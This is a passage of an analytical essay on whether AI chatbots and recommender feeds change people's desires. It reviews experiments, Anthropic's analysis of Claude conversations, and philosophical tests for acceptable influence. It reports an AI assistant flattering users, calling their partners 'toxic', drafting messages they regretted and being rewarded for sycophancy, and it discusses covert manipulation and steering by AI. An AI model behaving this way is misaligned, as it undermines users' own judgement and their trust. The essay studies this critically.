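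Across all participants, each shift was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation. According to the paper's abstract, preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. But the open-ended group moved almost as far towards AI as the personal group, even though only about 10% of its conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group. A little personal conversation may be enough to shift preferences, or it may have a larger effect when people start it themselves.

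More seriously, the groups differed before the trial began. In the personal group, 31.6% already chose AI, compared with 20.2% in the non-personal group. With roughly 330 people in each, random assignment would rarely produce such a gap. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 remained in the analysis, and those who disliked confiding in AI may have been more likely to leave the personal group. Adjusting for initial preferences helps but can't remove every difference between those who stayed and those who left.

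The researchers also looked for features of the conversations that correlated with a later preference for AI. The strongest correlation was with how often the chatbot validated the user's feelings. Its questions about personal information had no clear relationship with that preference. These correlations within the trial may not be causal, because a person who was already warming to the chatbot would probably tell it more about her feelings and so receive more validation.

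Of the experiments on social learning, this trial comes closest to measuring a lasting desire, because the researchers asked participants directly whom they wanted to talk to, and did so after a month. But they relied on self-reports and didn't check whom participants actually confided in. A changed answer also doesn't have to mean a changed desire. Someone who had never confided in a chatbot might simply have discovered that it suits her, as Russell might discover that he likes durian.

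### Reports that AI makes people robotic

In August 2026, several news outlets reported that people may become more like robots after dealing with AI. The reports trace back to one paper by Ozturkcan and colleagues in *AI & Society*, on robots and chatbots in customer service. The University of Birmingham's press release, *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots*, says that the research "has found" that such interactions can reshape how customers see themselves. But the paper is entirely theoretical and involved no tests on people, as Nield (2026) points out in *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn*.

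The paper argues that people tend to mirror whoever they are talking to, and that AI systems respond best to users who are clear and predictable. After many conversations, people might gradually come to express themselves that way, and eventually see themselves differently. The paper calls the result "robotoid humanness".

In Nautilus' *Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?* (2026), Inci Toral-Manson, one of the researchers, lists what she sees as early signs: people speak differently to voice assistants, write job applications for screening software, and avoid certain words so their writing isn't mistaken for a chatbot's. These are all changes in behavior that make sense in the circumstances, and they may not carry over to other situations. Someone who speaks slowly to his phone may talk normally to his sister a minute later.

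The proposed experiments would measure whether people express themselves more predictably over repeated conversations with AI. To support the larger claim, they would also have to show that the change persists when people talk to each other. Even then, people could be speaking in a flatter way without any change in what they want.

### How long the effects last, and in whom

The experiments on people measured different things, mostly over very short periods.

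| Experiment | Belief | Conduct | Desire or intention | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and line lengths | – | Answers given aloud | – | During the task |
| Writing assistants | Opinions in a survey | Text written | Views on what the law should be, in some cases | Soon after writing |
| Sycophantic advice | Being in the right | Apologies in letters | Repairing the relationship, returning to the adviser | After one reply or conversation |
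| Five-minute conversations | How supportive and judgmental a partner is | – | Whom to talk to next time | Just after the conversation |
| A month with ChatGPT | – | – | Whom to talk to about personal issues | Day 28 |

Social learning in ordinary life takes years. A teenager's taste in music or clothes forms through thousands of small reactions from people whose opinion she cares about, and those are different people at 13 and at 17. None of the experiments came close to reproducing this, and the month-long trial ended too early to show whether people who had turned towards AI later drifted back.

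The larger gap in the evidence concerns children. If they learn what to want partly by inferring the preferences of those around them, as Russell suggests, an AI companion might influence a seven-year-old more than it would her parents. The only children in these experiments were Vollmer and colleagues' 43 pupils, and only 22 of them answered alongside the robots, in a single session with 18 sets of lines. Those 22 conformed to the robots and adults did not, which is a reason for concern. But the robots followed a script, and nobody asked the children afterwards what they liked. Vollmer and colleagues say that little is known about how long-term exposure to social robots affects children's development.

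## AI in everyday use, observed and surveyed

Most of the experiments described so far lasted minutes or weeks. Records of everyday use cover millions of people over years, but they are hard to interpret. As Ashton and Franklin noted, a system's predictions may improve because it has learned its users' tastes, changed those tastes, or taught users to behave in whatever way scores well on its objective.

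### Finding a taste or creating one

Suppose a video app shows Omar ten cooking videos a day. In January he clicks on three of them. By June most of the videos are about Sichuan food, and he clicks on six. The app may have found a taste he always had, or five months of videos may have created it. The log fits both explanations because the app showed him no Sichuan videos in January, so there is no record of how he would have reacted to them then. Data from a million more users with the same gap wouldn't show which explanation is right. Omar may also have no taste for Sichuan food, and click only because he has learned that it makes an annoying advert go away.

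A comparison group would supply the missing record. In January the company could pick 1,000 users at random and keep Sichuan videos out of their feeds. In June it would show the same ten Sichuan videos to them and to 1,000 ordinary users. If both groups click on six, the feed did not create the interest, and people either had it already or got it elsewhere, perhaps from a hit television series set in Chengdu. If the ordinary users click on six and the comparison group clicks on only three, the feed accounts for the other three. The company still wouldn't know whether the feed gave people a new taste or let them discover one they already had, as Russell might by trying durian.

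Past clicks are a poor substitute for such a test. Ashton and Franklin point out that recommenders show popular items more often, which makes those items even more popular. The data companies use to train and test a recommender therefore already reflects its influence. A recommender that predicts those clicks well may partly be predicting the effects of its earlier recommendations.

### Switching feeds off

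Researchers have run controlled experiments on social media, mostly to find out whether feeds affect politics. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. According to Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, the change substantially altered the political content that people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Other studies of Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes, although users saw a lot of content from like-minded people.

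Video recommendations have produced similar results. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube. They set the recommendations to create "filter bubbles", which mostly show people views they already hold, and "rabbit holes", which lead them towards more extreme videos. Neither had much effect on attitudes. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania. The experiments are good evidence against rapid conversion, but they didn't test the effect of watching a feed every evening for a year.

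One experiment on X did find an effect on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down in people's feeds. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggests that hostility matters more than ideology, which would help explain why experiments that only adjusted the ideological mix found so little. The expert also cautions that the experiment took place in the most heated phase of the 2024 US election and measured only short-term effects.

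### Switching a feed on

Gauthier's team ran an experiment that suggests another explanation for the null results. In summer 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited 4,965 active American users, about three-quarters of whom already had the algorithmic feed. They randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. Some users therefore switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had.

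The table compares people who stayed with their original feed (first figure) with those who switched (second figure).

| | Switched algorithm on | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% → 82.1% | 80.5% → 78.9% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% → 25.2% | 23.4% → 22.4% |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% → 40.9% | 41.0% → 40.2% |
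| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% → 11.7% | 9.8% → 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on made people's views on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations overall, while switching it off had no significant effect. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by whom people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those from traditional news outlets. People who used the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists, and those who later switched to the chronological feed kept following them. The chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so it still included the activists' posts.

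If so, the Facebook and Instagram experiment came too late to detect this kind of effect, because it took the algorithm away from people who had already been using it. This is as if Omar's app had stopped showing Sichuan videos only to people who had watched them for months.

The explanation is plausible, but nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The researchers compared people who had chosen the chronological feed with a group that mostly had X's default feed, and the first group may be easier to influence. New follows also probably explain only part of the effect. The share of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 percentage points, half the rise in the share with an unfavourable view of Zelensky, though people who already followed one such account may have added others.

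The result also complicates Russell's test of removing the influence. Switching off X's algorithm leaves some of its influence in the list of accounts the user follows. In the terms of Franklin and colleagues' diagram, her behaviour has altered her choice architecture. To find out whether she has changed too, researchers would have to restore her old list as well as her old feed.

### Political attitudes as a measure of desire

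These experiments measured political attitudes, such as views on the death penalty, which can change with a person's beliefs even if her desires stay the same. A list of policy priorities is closer to a desire because it reflects what someone wants the government to deal with first, and the X algorithm shifted such lists by 0.11 standard deviations. But a person may have moved crime up her list only because her feed convinced her that there is more of it.

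Political attitudes can also be unusually hard to change. Gauthier and colleagues added questions about policy and current events because they expected the answers to be less rigid than party loyalty. Someone's party may be part of her identity, and she hears about politics from family, colleagues and television as well as from her feed. She may have no similar commitment to particular trainers, holidays or kitchen worktops. A feed that can't change her vote might still make her want a new kitchen, and an experiment on polarisation wouldn't detect that.

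Among users' desires, the X experiment came closest to measuring the desire to use X. Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. But the researchers measured this while the algorithm was still running, so people may have used X more because the feed suited them better, without developing a lasting desire to use it.

### What Claude's users hand over

Research on chatbots in everyday use has relied more on reading people's conversations with them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might "disempower" people by leading them to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really theirs, or to actions that conflict with their values.

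A distorted value judgement is the closest of these to a changed desire. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to leave a job. She cares most about creative fulfilment, but after talking to Claude she starts giving more weight to pay and job titles.

It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for distortion. A smaller Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest from "none" to "severe". For value judgements, "severe" meant that the user systematically handed moral judgement to the AI, for example by saying she trusted only its ethical guidance. For actions, it meant that she delegated many decisions in different areas of her life to the AI.

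| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but at these rates a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe cases a day involving value judgements. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

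In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. In another, it called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. The users had nearly always asked for these verdicts and seldom disputed them. Anthropic therefore describes the problem as people voluntarily giving up their judgement and Claude going along with it. This differs from manipulation but could have a similar result. A woman who asks forty times whether her boyfriend treats her well may end up replacing her own standard for a good boyfriend with Claude's, although neither she nor Anthropic intended this.

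The rates are less certain than they look because the test of the grading was lenient. The researchers compared the model's grades with human ratings on a four-level scale, and over 95% fell within one level of the human's. A grader that called every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The researchers say the figures give a broad picture, not a precise measurement.

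### Regret, ratings and trends

The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. In 0.018% of conversations, they found signs that someone had acted against her own values. Typically she had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". They found no cases in which someone's value judgements had changed in this way.

Sharma's team acknowledges that little can be concluded from that absence. The method depends on people expressing regret or something similar in the same conversation. Someone who has fully adopted new priorities has no reason to regret them, so the method is least likely to detect the most complete changes. For example, it would not have flagged Ruth's cooking assistant in month six, when she was giving the assistant five stars.

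To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers analysed more than 500,000 others that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was below average when there were signs that someone's values or actions had actually been distorted. This is partly a result of the method, because one of the signs was regret, and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. The result for beliefs is more informative. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated the conversation better than average, presumably because they didn't know the belief was false.

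A company that trained directly on these ratings could therefore encourage the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models would do so, using 360 invented situations in which a user invites Claude to take over. Choosing the replies that the reward model scored highest had little effect on how common disempowering replies were.

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. That rise roughly coincided with the release of the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase unfolded over several months. Conversations about high-risk topics also became more common, but that doesn't fully explain the increase, because the rates rose within those topics too.

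A change in what people choose to rate could produce the same trend. Suppose 5 of every 100 rated conversations are disempowering and 40 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, 5 of every 80 rated conversations are disempowering, and the rate rises from 5% to 6.25% even though Claude treats users the same as before. The researchers mention this among other possible explanations and can't tell which is right.

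They read each conversation separately, so they couldn't see what a user did afterward unless she mentioned it in the same chat. They also had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell whether Claude caused what users did. For example, a woman who leaves her partner after Claude calls him toxic might have left him anyway.

### The same wishes two years later

Researchers could recognise an unusual change in people's wishes more easily if they knew how much those wishes normally change. In 2023, participants in a study called PRISM wrote a few sentences about how they wanted AI to behave. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 of them about 22 months later and showed them what they had written. 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. Over the same period, the share of these people who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. Much heavier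 use evidently didn't transform what they said they wanted from AI.

The researchers then invited participants to edit their text until it matched their current preferences, and 46.8% did. At least 39% must therefore have changed a text they had agreed still represented them. The edits were usually short, averaging 121 characters, or roughly one sentence. Some only corrected the wording, while others added exceptions or dropped a rule. Only one theme, the wish for guidance tailored to the user, became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%.

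These figures may overstate how stable the wishes were. Participants saw their old answer before giving a new one, and approving an existing answer is easier than thinking the question through again. In the choice-blindness experiments, people often went along with answers they had never given. Having participants write a new answer before seeing the old one would have been a harder test. Only about a third of the original 1,500 participants returned. Wishes about how AI should behave may also be more or less stable than wishes for company or takeaway.

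Participants' ratings also favoured qualities that many people would not ask for. In blind comparisons, they preferred models trained on the first study's ratings over an ordinary model. The trained models were more sycophantic and did more to build a relationship with the user. Among replies similar in length and other measured qualities, each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale was associated with a rating about 2 points higher out of 100. A company could therefore be training its chatbot towards something its users never mentioned wanting, even if yearly checks showed that their written wishes had barely changed.

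### Companions and loneliness

People often write online about their attachments to chatbots. For *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions and extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions. They sorted the companions into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and philosopher, and looked for six signs of behavioural addiction, including anxiety after quitting and failed attempts to stop.

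The signs varied with the chatbot's role. Romantic partners were most often linked with using the chatbot to manage one's mood (38%) and with strong attachment (15%). Disruption to everyday life was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%), even though users credited these companions with practical benefits such as personal growth. Products that seem more sensible than an AI girlfriend may therefore still disrupt users' lives. But the disruption may also have come first, since people whose lives are already in disorder have more reason to look for a coach.

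None of these percentages measures how common addiction is. The researchers inferred the signs from what people wrote and did not diagnose anyone. People who post about their companions probably have stronger feelings about them than most users do, and for the largest community, the researchers analysed only posts that other members had upvoted. Some of the signs are also weak evidence on their own, since people use music and long walks to manage their moods too.

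Surveys can reach people who never post, but a single survey can't separate cause from effect. If one found that young people who use AI as a friend are lonelier than those who don't, the AI might have made them lonely, or lonely people might be more likely to look for an AI friend.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 young people, 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely ones and a quarter of the others start using an AI friend, so 100 users are lonely and 200 aren't. One in three users is then lonely, compared with one in seven non-users (100 of 700), even though the AI friend had no effect on anyone.

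The same figures could appear even if AI friends reduced loneliness. If 130 lonely people had started using an AI friend and 30 of them had stopped being lonely because of it, a survey would still find 100 lonely people among the 300 users. Something else, such as moving to a new city, could also make a person lonely and give her more time to talk to a chatbot.

Randomised trials of companion chatbots avoid this problem by assigning people to use one or not, but the trials so far, like the 28-day study with OpenAI, have lasted only weeks. To learn more from surveys, researchers could ask the same teenagers about their loneliness and friendships every few months, starting before any of them had an AI friend. They could then see whether loneliness usually came before the AI friend, though they would still have to rule out other causes, such as a move to a new city.

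## Which changes of desire are acceptable

If the company behind Omar's video app ran the comparison and found that the feed had given him a taste for Sichuan food, it still wouldn't know whether it had done anything wrong. Teachers, friends and therapists also change what people want, often on purpose, and people are often grateful to them.

A ban on all such influence would therefore forbid too much. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) discuss proposals to classify all intentional influence by AI as manipulation in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They reply that software that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises is supposed to change what the student believes, and would be useless if it didn't. People can also ask for influence, for example by telling a recommender system to get them to learn more maths.

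In *The Value Change Problem* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. For example, a chatbot that steers a user back to the preferences it first learned she had may harm her, even if it gives her no new desires.

We could judge whether a change of desire is acceptable by asking the person, before or after the change, whether she approves of it, by working out what she would think if she were better informed, or by looking at how the change came about. Each test gives sensible answers in many cases but bad ones in others.

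### Asking the person before or after

If Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well, she seems to have given it permission to make her like vegetables. Companies could ask for this kind of permission more often. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answer into account. They note, though, that platforms would often lose money by doing this.

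But a person's earlier self may have the worse judgement. A man brought up to despise his neighbours would refuse a friendship that he knew would end his contempt. If his prior approval were necessary, it would be wrong to befriend him in order to end it.

Someone who refuses a change of desire may also be unable to know what he is refusing. The philosopher L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that change a person's core preferences and that she has to go through to learn what they are like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example. In *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and tell you it is fabulous, but their advice is hard to use because becoming vampires may have changed what they enjoy. Paul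 (2019) points out that no human can know beforehand what it will be like, so you can't make a fully informed choice either way.

Some philosophers would instead judge a change of desire by the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own desires. In a 1971 essay, Harry Frankfurt described an addict who craves a drug but wants not to be moved by the craving. Removing the craving would give him the will he wants to have, which helps explain why treating his addiction seems so different from causing it.

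In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) objects that meta-preferences often change along with ordinary preferences. His example is someone who values his friends and volunteer work more than having a child, and is happy to be that sort of person. If he adopts, he will probably come to value his child more, and be happy to be that sort of person instead. Pettigrew also asks why meta-preferences should take priority when they conflict with ordinary preferences. Someone who loves pop music but wishes she preferred opera could learn to prefer it, or she could give up the wish.

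In public policy, Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed asking people afterwards as a test for nudges, which are changes in how someone presents a choice, such as putting healthy food first on a menu. Under their test, a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged would judge themselves better off as a result.

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) describes a problem that Paul and Sunstein found with this test. Suppose a government nudges the man in Pettigrew's example into adopting a child. He soon loves the child and is glad about the nudge, so the nudge passes the test. But the government has pushed him into a life he didn't want, knowing that living it would make him approve.

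Another of Pettigrew's cases shows that being glad of a choice later can be a bad reason to make it, even when the choice is one's own. Deborah has a virus. If she gets pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk, so she should obviously wait. But if she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and will not wish she had had a different one.

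Whether someone approves of a change in their desires can also depend on when you ask them. At 1:00, Pettigrew wants to spend five minutes on social media. At 1:05 he wants to stay for half an hour, and would give the app a good rating if asked. By 1:31 he wishes he had logged off.

Approval afterwards is especially weak evidence when people have adapted to having few options. The philosopher Jon Elster called the resulting desires adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox's contentment without grapes doesn't justify putting them out of his reach. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have made a similar point about people in poverty or under oppression who have learned not to want more. Ruth's five stars in month six may be a mild case, if she stopped caring about cooking because the assistant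 had convinced her that she was bad at it.

Elster didn't object in principle to fitting one's desires to the world. He contrasted the fox, who doesn't know why he has stopped wanting grapes, with someone who practises "character planning", deliberately learning to want what she can have.

Requiring a person to approve of a change both before and after it would rule out the nudge towards adoption, but it would also let the man who despises his neighbours block his own improvement indefinitely. The requirement also ignores how strongly each self feels. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew instead proposes averaging the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves, with some weight for each.

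### What people would want on reflection

In the full version of Thaler and Sunstein's test, as Pettigrew describes it, we imagine what a person would say after the nudge if she had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to think and no biases. Many fields use idealised preferences like these to define a person's real interests.

It works well when a desire rests on a mistake. The woman whose assistant hid the fitness tracker's subscription fee would no longer want the tracker if she knew about the fee. Ruth might want to cook again if she saw her whole log.

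This test works less well when people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Suppose an employer nudges a woman to raise her pension contribution from £140 a month to £200. She would have stayed at £140 because she cares much less about her life at seventy than about her life now. If that is a bias, we remove it before imagining her answer, and she welcomes the nudge. If it is one of her preferences, we leave it in and she objects. Economists and philosophers disagree about how much someone may rationally discount her future, so the answer depends on who applies the test.

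Franklin and colleagues add that the ideal of calm, informed reflection is itself a preference about how to form preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in more emotional moments. A man might decide to propose at the end of a wonderful evening and think the decision would have been worse if he had made it by listing the pros and cons.

Reflection also doesn't settle Pettigrew's cases. Deborah can know everything about the virus and still love her child. The man can reflect carefully before adopting and decide against it, but if he does adopt, he can reflect just as carefully and be glad he did. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls informed preferences a partial solution. They deal with changes that come from learning or reasoning, but when someone's values drift or are transformed by an experience, the new values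 may be no better informed than the old ones.

### Looking at how the change came about

Ammann judges a change of values by the process that produced it, not by whether the new values are better than the old ones. She describes a man who is bored by jazz but suspects that he is missing something. He listens attentively for weeks, goes to concerts and comes to love it. A woman also comes to love jazz, but only after joining a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Ammann distinguishes the two cases on the grounds that the man directed the process himself and could have slowed it, stopped it or changed course at any time.

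A third person gets into jazz because a recommender fills their feed with it. Ammann considers this case mixed. Nobody coerced the user, but they didn't set out to learn about jazz, and the company designed the feed largely to make money. A feed that encourages compulsive viewing also makes it harder to stop and think. Omar's case is similar, and it would seem more acceptable if the app had a working button to show fewer cooking videos.

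Looking at the process can reveal a wrong that before-and-after tests miss. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* (2022) considers someone choosing between law and another career who prefers neither. She doesn't think they are equally good either, since a slightly higher salary in one wouldn't settle the matter. She has to decide how to weigh her values, or what kind of person to be, which the article calls "formative autonomy". If somebody nudges her into law, she may become a lawyer without ever making that decision. The nudge doesn't override a preference, because she didn't have one yet, and she may well enjoy the work.

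School is the most awkward counterexample to the idea that a change of desire is acceptable only if it is self-directed. Seven-year-olds don't choose to go, can't leave, and often don't know what their teachers are trying to make them care about, so much of ordinary education would be unacceptable by that standard. Ammann regards her account as a starting point and says she wants to test it on parenting and education.

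Adults sometimes have good reason to give up control too. An alcoholic might ask a clinic not to let her leave for two weeks because she expects to want to leave. Someone can also arrive at terrible values through a process he controls throughout. A man could come to despise his neighbours through several years of reading and thinking, with nobody pressing him. Ammann's test isn't meant for judging whether those values are good, so an AI system can't rely on it alone when he asks for more to read.

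### A pill that makes someone more satisfied

These tests give very different results in a case devised by the philosopher Richard Arneson. He imagines being married, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will instantly remove all those desires. If he takes it, he will want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, but he will be more satisfied over his lifetime than if he refuses.

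Assume that he is already happy, that he knows exactly what the pill does and doesn't want it, and that after taking it he would never want to reverse it. Leave aside the harm to his family.

| Test | Should he get the pill? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | No | He would lose everything he cares about |
| Approval afterwards | Yes | He is more satisfied and misses nothing |
| Approval both times | No | He objects beforehand |
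| Approval on informed reflection | Depends on when he reflects | He has no false beliefs to correct, before or after |
| A process he controls | No | Someone would have to give it to him against his will, and he couldn't stop halfway |

An AI system that maximised people's lifetime satisfaction would score highest by putting the pill in his coffee.

The case for the pill is that it does give him more of what he will want, and he will have no complaint. Someone in love with a person who will never love her back might gladly take a pill to end it, but unlike him, she wants to lose her desire. Arneson's pill is disturbing because the case for it rests on desires he would have only if he took it.

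Parfit gave a simpler example of this in *Reasons and Persons*. Someone offers to addict you to a drug whose only effect is a very strong desire for another dose each morning. You will always have a supply, so you can satisfy the desire at once. Hardly anybody would accept, yet the drug would improve your life if a life goes better the more strong desires it contains and satisfies. Parfit's alternative was to count only preferences about one's life as a whole. That handles the drug, since the addict would still prefer not to be addicted, but not Arneson's pill, which also replaces his preferences about his life as a whole.

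Pettigrew's weighted average gives a less absolute answer. For illustration, suppose Arneson's present self rates his current life at 90 out of 100 and life after the pill at 20, while his later self would rate life after the pill at 100. If he refuses, his later self will keep his present views and also give 90. Let *w* be the combined weight of his selves before the pill, and assume that they all agree. The two lives then score

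refusing: 90*w* + 90(1 − *w*) = 90

taking it: 20*w* + 100(1 − *w*) = 100 − 80*w*

Taking the pill scores higher than refusing it only if *w* is below one-eighth. If every year of an 80-year life has equal weight, a man of forty should refuse, because refusing scores 90 and taking the pill scores 60. But if his later self would rate life after the pill at 200, taking it would score 110 and he should accept.

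As with Bob and the conspiracy theories, the sum makes sense only if both selves use the same scale, and critics of Pettigrew's approach doubt that different selves are comparable. If they are comparable, taking the pill will always have the higher total as long as the pill is enjoyable enough. The result also depends heavily on the weights, and averaging doesn't determine what they should be.

### What makes influence manipulative

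Carroll, Chan and colleagues focus on the influencer. They reviewed definitions of manipulation and found four recurring features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

Looking for incentives to influence people is useful because developers can sometimes remove them. But a system can also manipulate people without such an incentive, for instance if it learns to imitate manipulative people in its training data.

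Intent is meant to distinguish planned influence from accidental influence. In the paper's definition, a system intends to influence someone if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. The paper adds that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and doesn't excuse its designers.

Under a formal definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which the paper cites, an agent intended an action if, roughly, it took the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to turn out better, judged by its own goals and model of the world. To apply this definition, researchers need to know those goals and that model. They may be able to read both in a chess program's code, but in a language model, the goals and world model are implicit in billions of numbers, if they exist at all, and may not include categories like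 a person's beliefs and preferences.

Another approach is to change the effects of a system's actions and watch how it responds. Researchers could test Ruth's cooking assistant on simulated users who cook more when reminded of the burned risotto. If the assistant drops that reminder and finds another that leads to orders, it is evidently pursuing orders, whatever is going on inside it. But almost any system that keeps learning from orders would do this, so the test can detect persistent steering but can't show whether it is deliberate.

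Leaving intent out of the definition also creates a problem. During training, a system tries many things at random. If it once frightens a user into staying online and never does so again, most people would call that an accident, but the definition could still include it.

Covertness is the degree to which someone is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. According to Carroll, Chan and colleagues, if she knows about the influence and agrees to it, the system is persuading her, and if she knows and doesn't agree, it is coercing her. Manipulation therefore seems to require that she doesn't know, but it doesn't require lying. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can manipulate you by telling you about real recent crashes.

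Finding out what users know is difficult. Researchers can ask them, but users may be wrong about how the system works, and asking "Did it change your mind?" encourages people to say yes. The developers may not know what strategy the system has learned either. Researchers must also decide how much a person has to know for an influence not to be covert. She might be unaware that an algorithm chooses her posts, or know that it does but not what it maximises, or know both but not how the company trained it. By the strictest standard, nearly all of a recommender's influence is covert, because nearly every user is unaware of something important.

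Knowing in general that an AI can be biased may not be enough. Warnings about biased writing assistants did little to prevent shifts in people's attitudes, presumably because people still couldn't tell how the assistant was influencing the sentence in front of them.

The remaining part of the definition of manipulation is harm. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, because people tend not to bother changing a default. Some philosophers would call this beneficial manipulation, while others think that bypassing a person's judgement harms her even when the result is good. One definition says that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. But when the action changes her desires, we have to choose whether to judge "better off" by her old standards, her new ones or somebody else's. The definition of manipulation then depends on this choice,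 which is the same one that divided the tests on the pill.

### The argument that tastes never change

Stigler and Becker (1977) argue in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that economists do better to assume that desires don't really change, whereas everyone discussed so far has assumed that they do. Stigler and Becker compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody.

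They admit that they can't prove this and ask economists to judge it by its results. An economist who assumes fixed tastes can't end the search for the cause of a change in behaviour by saying that tastes changed, and has to look for something else that did, such as prices, incomes or skills.

Their best example is music. People who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it, which looks like a new taste. Stigler and Becker suggest that what people want is music *appreciation*, which they produce for themselves:

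*M* = *M*(*t*, *S*)

Here *M* is the amount of appreciation, *t* is the time spent listening and *S* is a stock of skill and experience, which the economists call consumption capital. Listening adds to *S*, so an experienced listener gets more appreciation out of an hour than a beginner does. Because the same amount of appreciation now takes her less time, she chooses more of it, even though her desire for it hasn't changed.

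Heroin works the other way round. The user wants euphoria, but each dose reduces the stock that produces it, so euphoria becomes more expensive. The theory predicts that if he is not very sensitive to this price, he will take more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria, even though his tastes haven't changed. It also predicts that taxes will have little effect on how much people consume of a harmfully addictive good, and a larger effect for a beneficially addictive one.

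Much of what looks like preference change may be learning, which is a serious argument for keeping a fixed reward function. Omar may have always liked bold flavours and learned from the videos where to find them. If so, developers could represent him with one unchanging reward function and include his knowledge and experience in the description of the situation.

As an account of human psychology, the theory is incomplete. In the two-button experiment, cocaine users favoured a dose too small to feel, and it is hard to see what they were producing for themselves by choosing it.

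Pettigrew questions whether an unchanging underlying desire can explain every apparent change in what someone wants. Someone who prefers a rollercoaster at twenty and a steam train at ninety may have wanted physical pleasure both times. It is harder to identify a desire that a man had both before and after adopting a child, and that first counted against being a parent and later counted in favour. A critic at the Mises Institute complains that Stigler and Becker rule out changes of taste by definition when they call them changes in consumption capital.

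They could fairly answer that a definition does no harm if it leads to good predictions, but it doesn't help much in deciding which changes are acceptable. If the man offered Arneson's pill has always wanted satisfaction above all, the pill makes it easy to get and he should swallow it. If he has always wanted a close family above all, the pill destroys forty years of capital. Both descriptions fit everything he did before the offer. Choosing between them means deciding whether his later contentment counts, and that is the question on which the tests gave different answers.

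Developers still face the same decision if they rewrite a DR-MDP to have a single reward function. *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* (2009) makes the related point that economics can't judge which arrangements are morally permissible without tastes, because those judgements depend on compromises between conflicting preferences.

### What AI could serve instead

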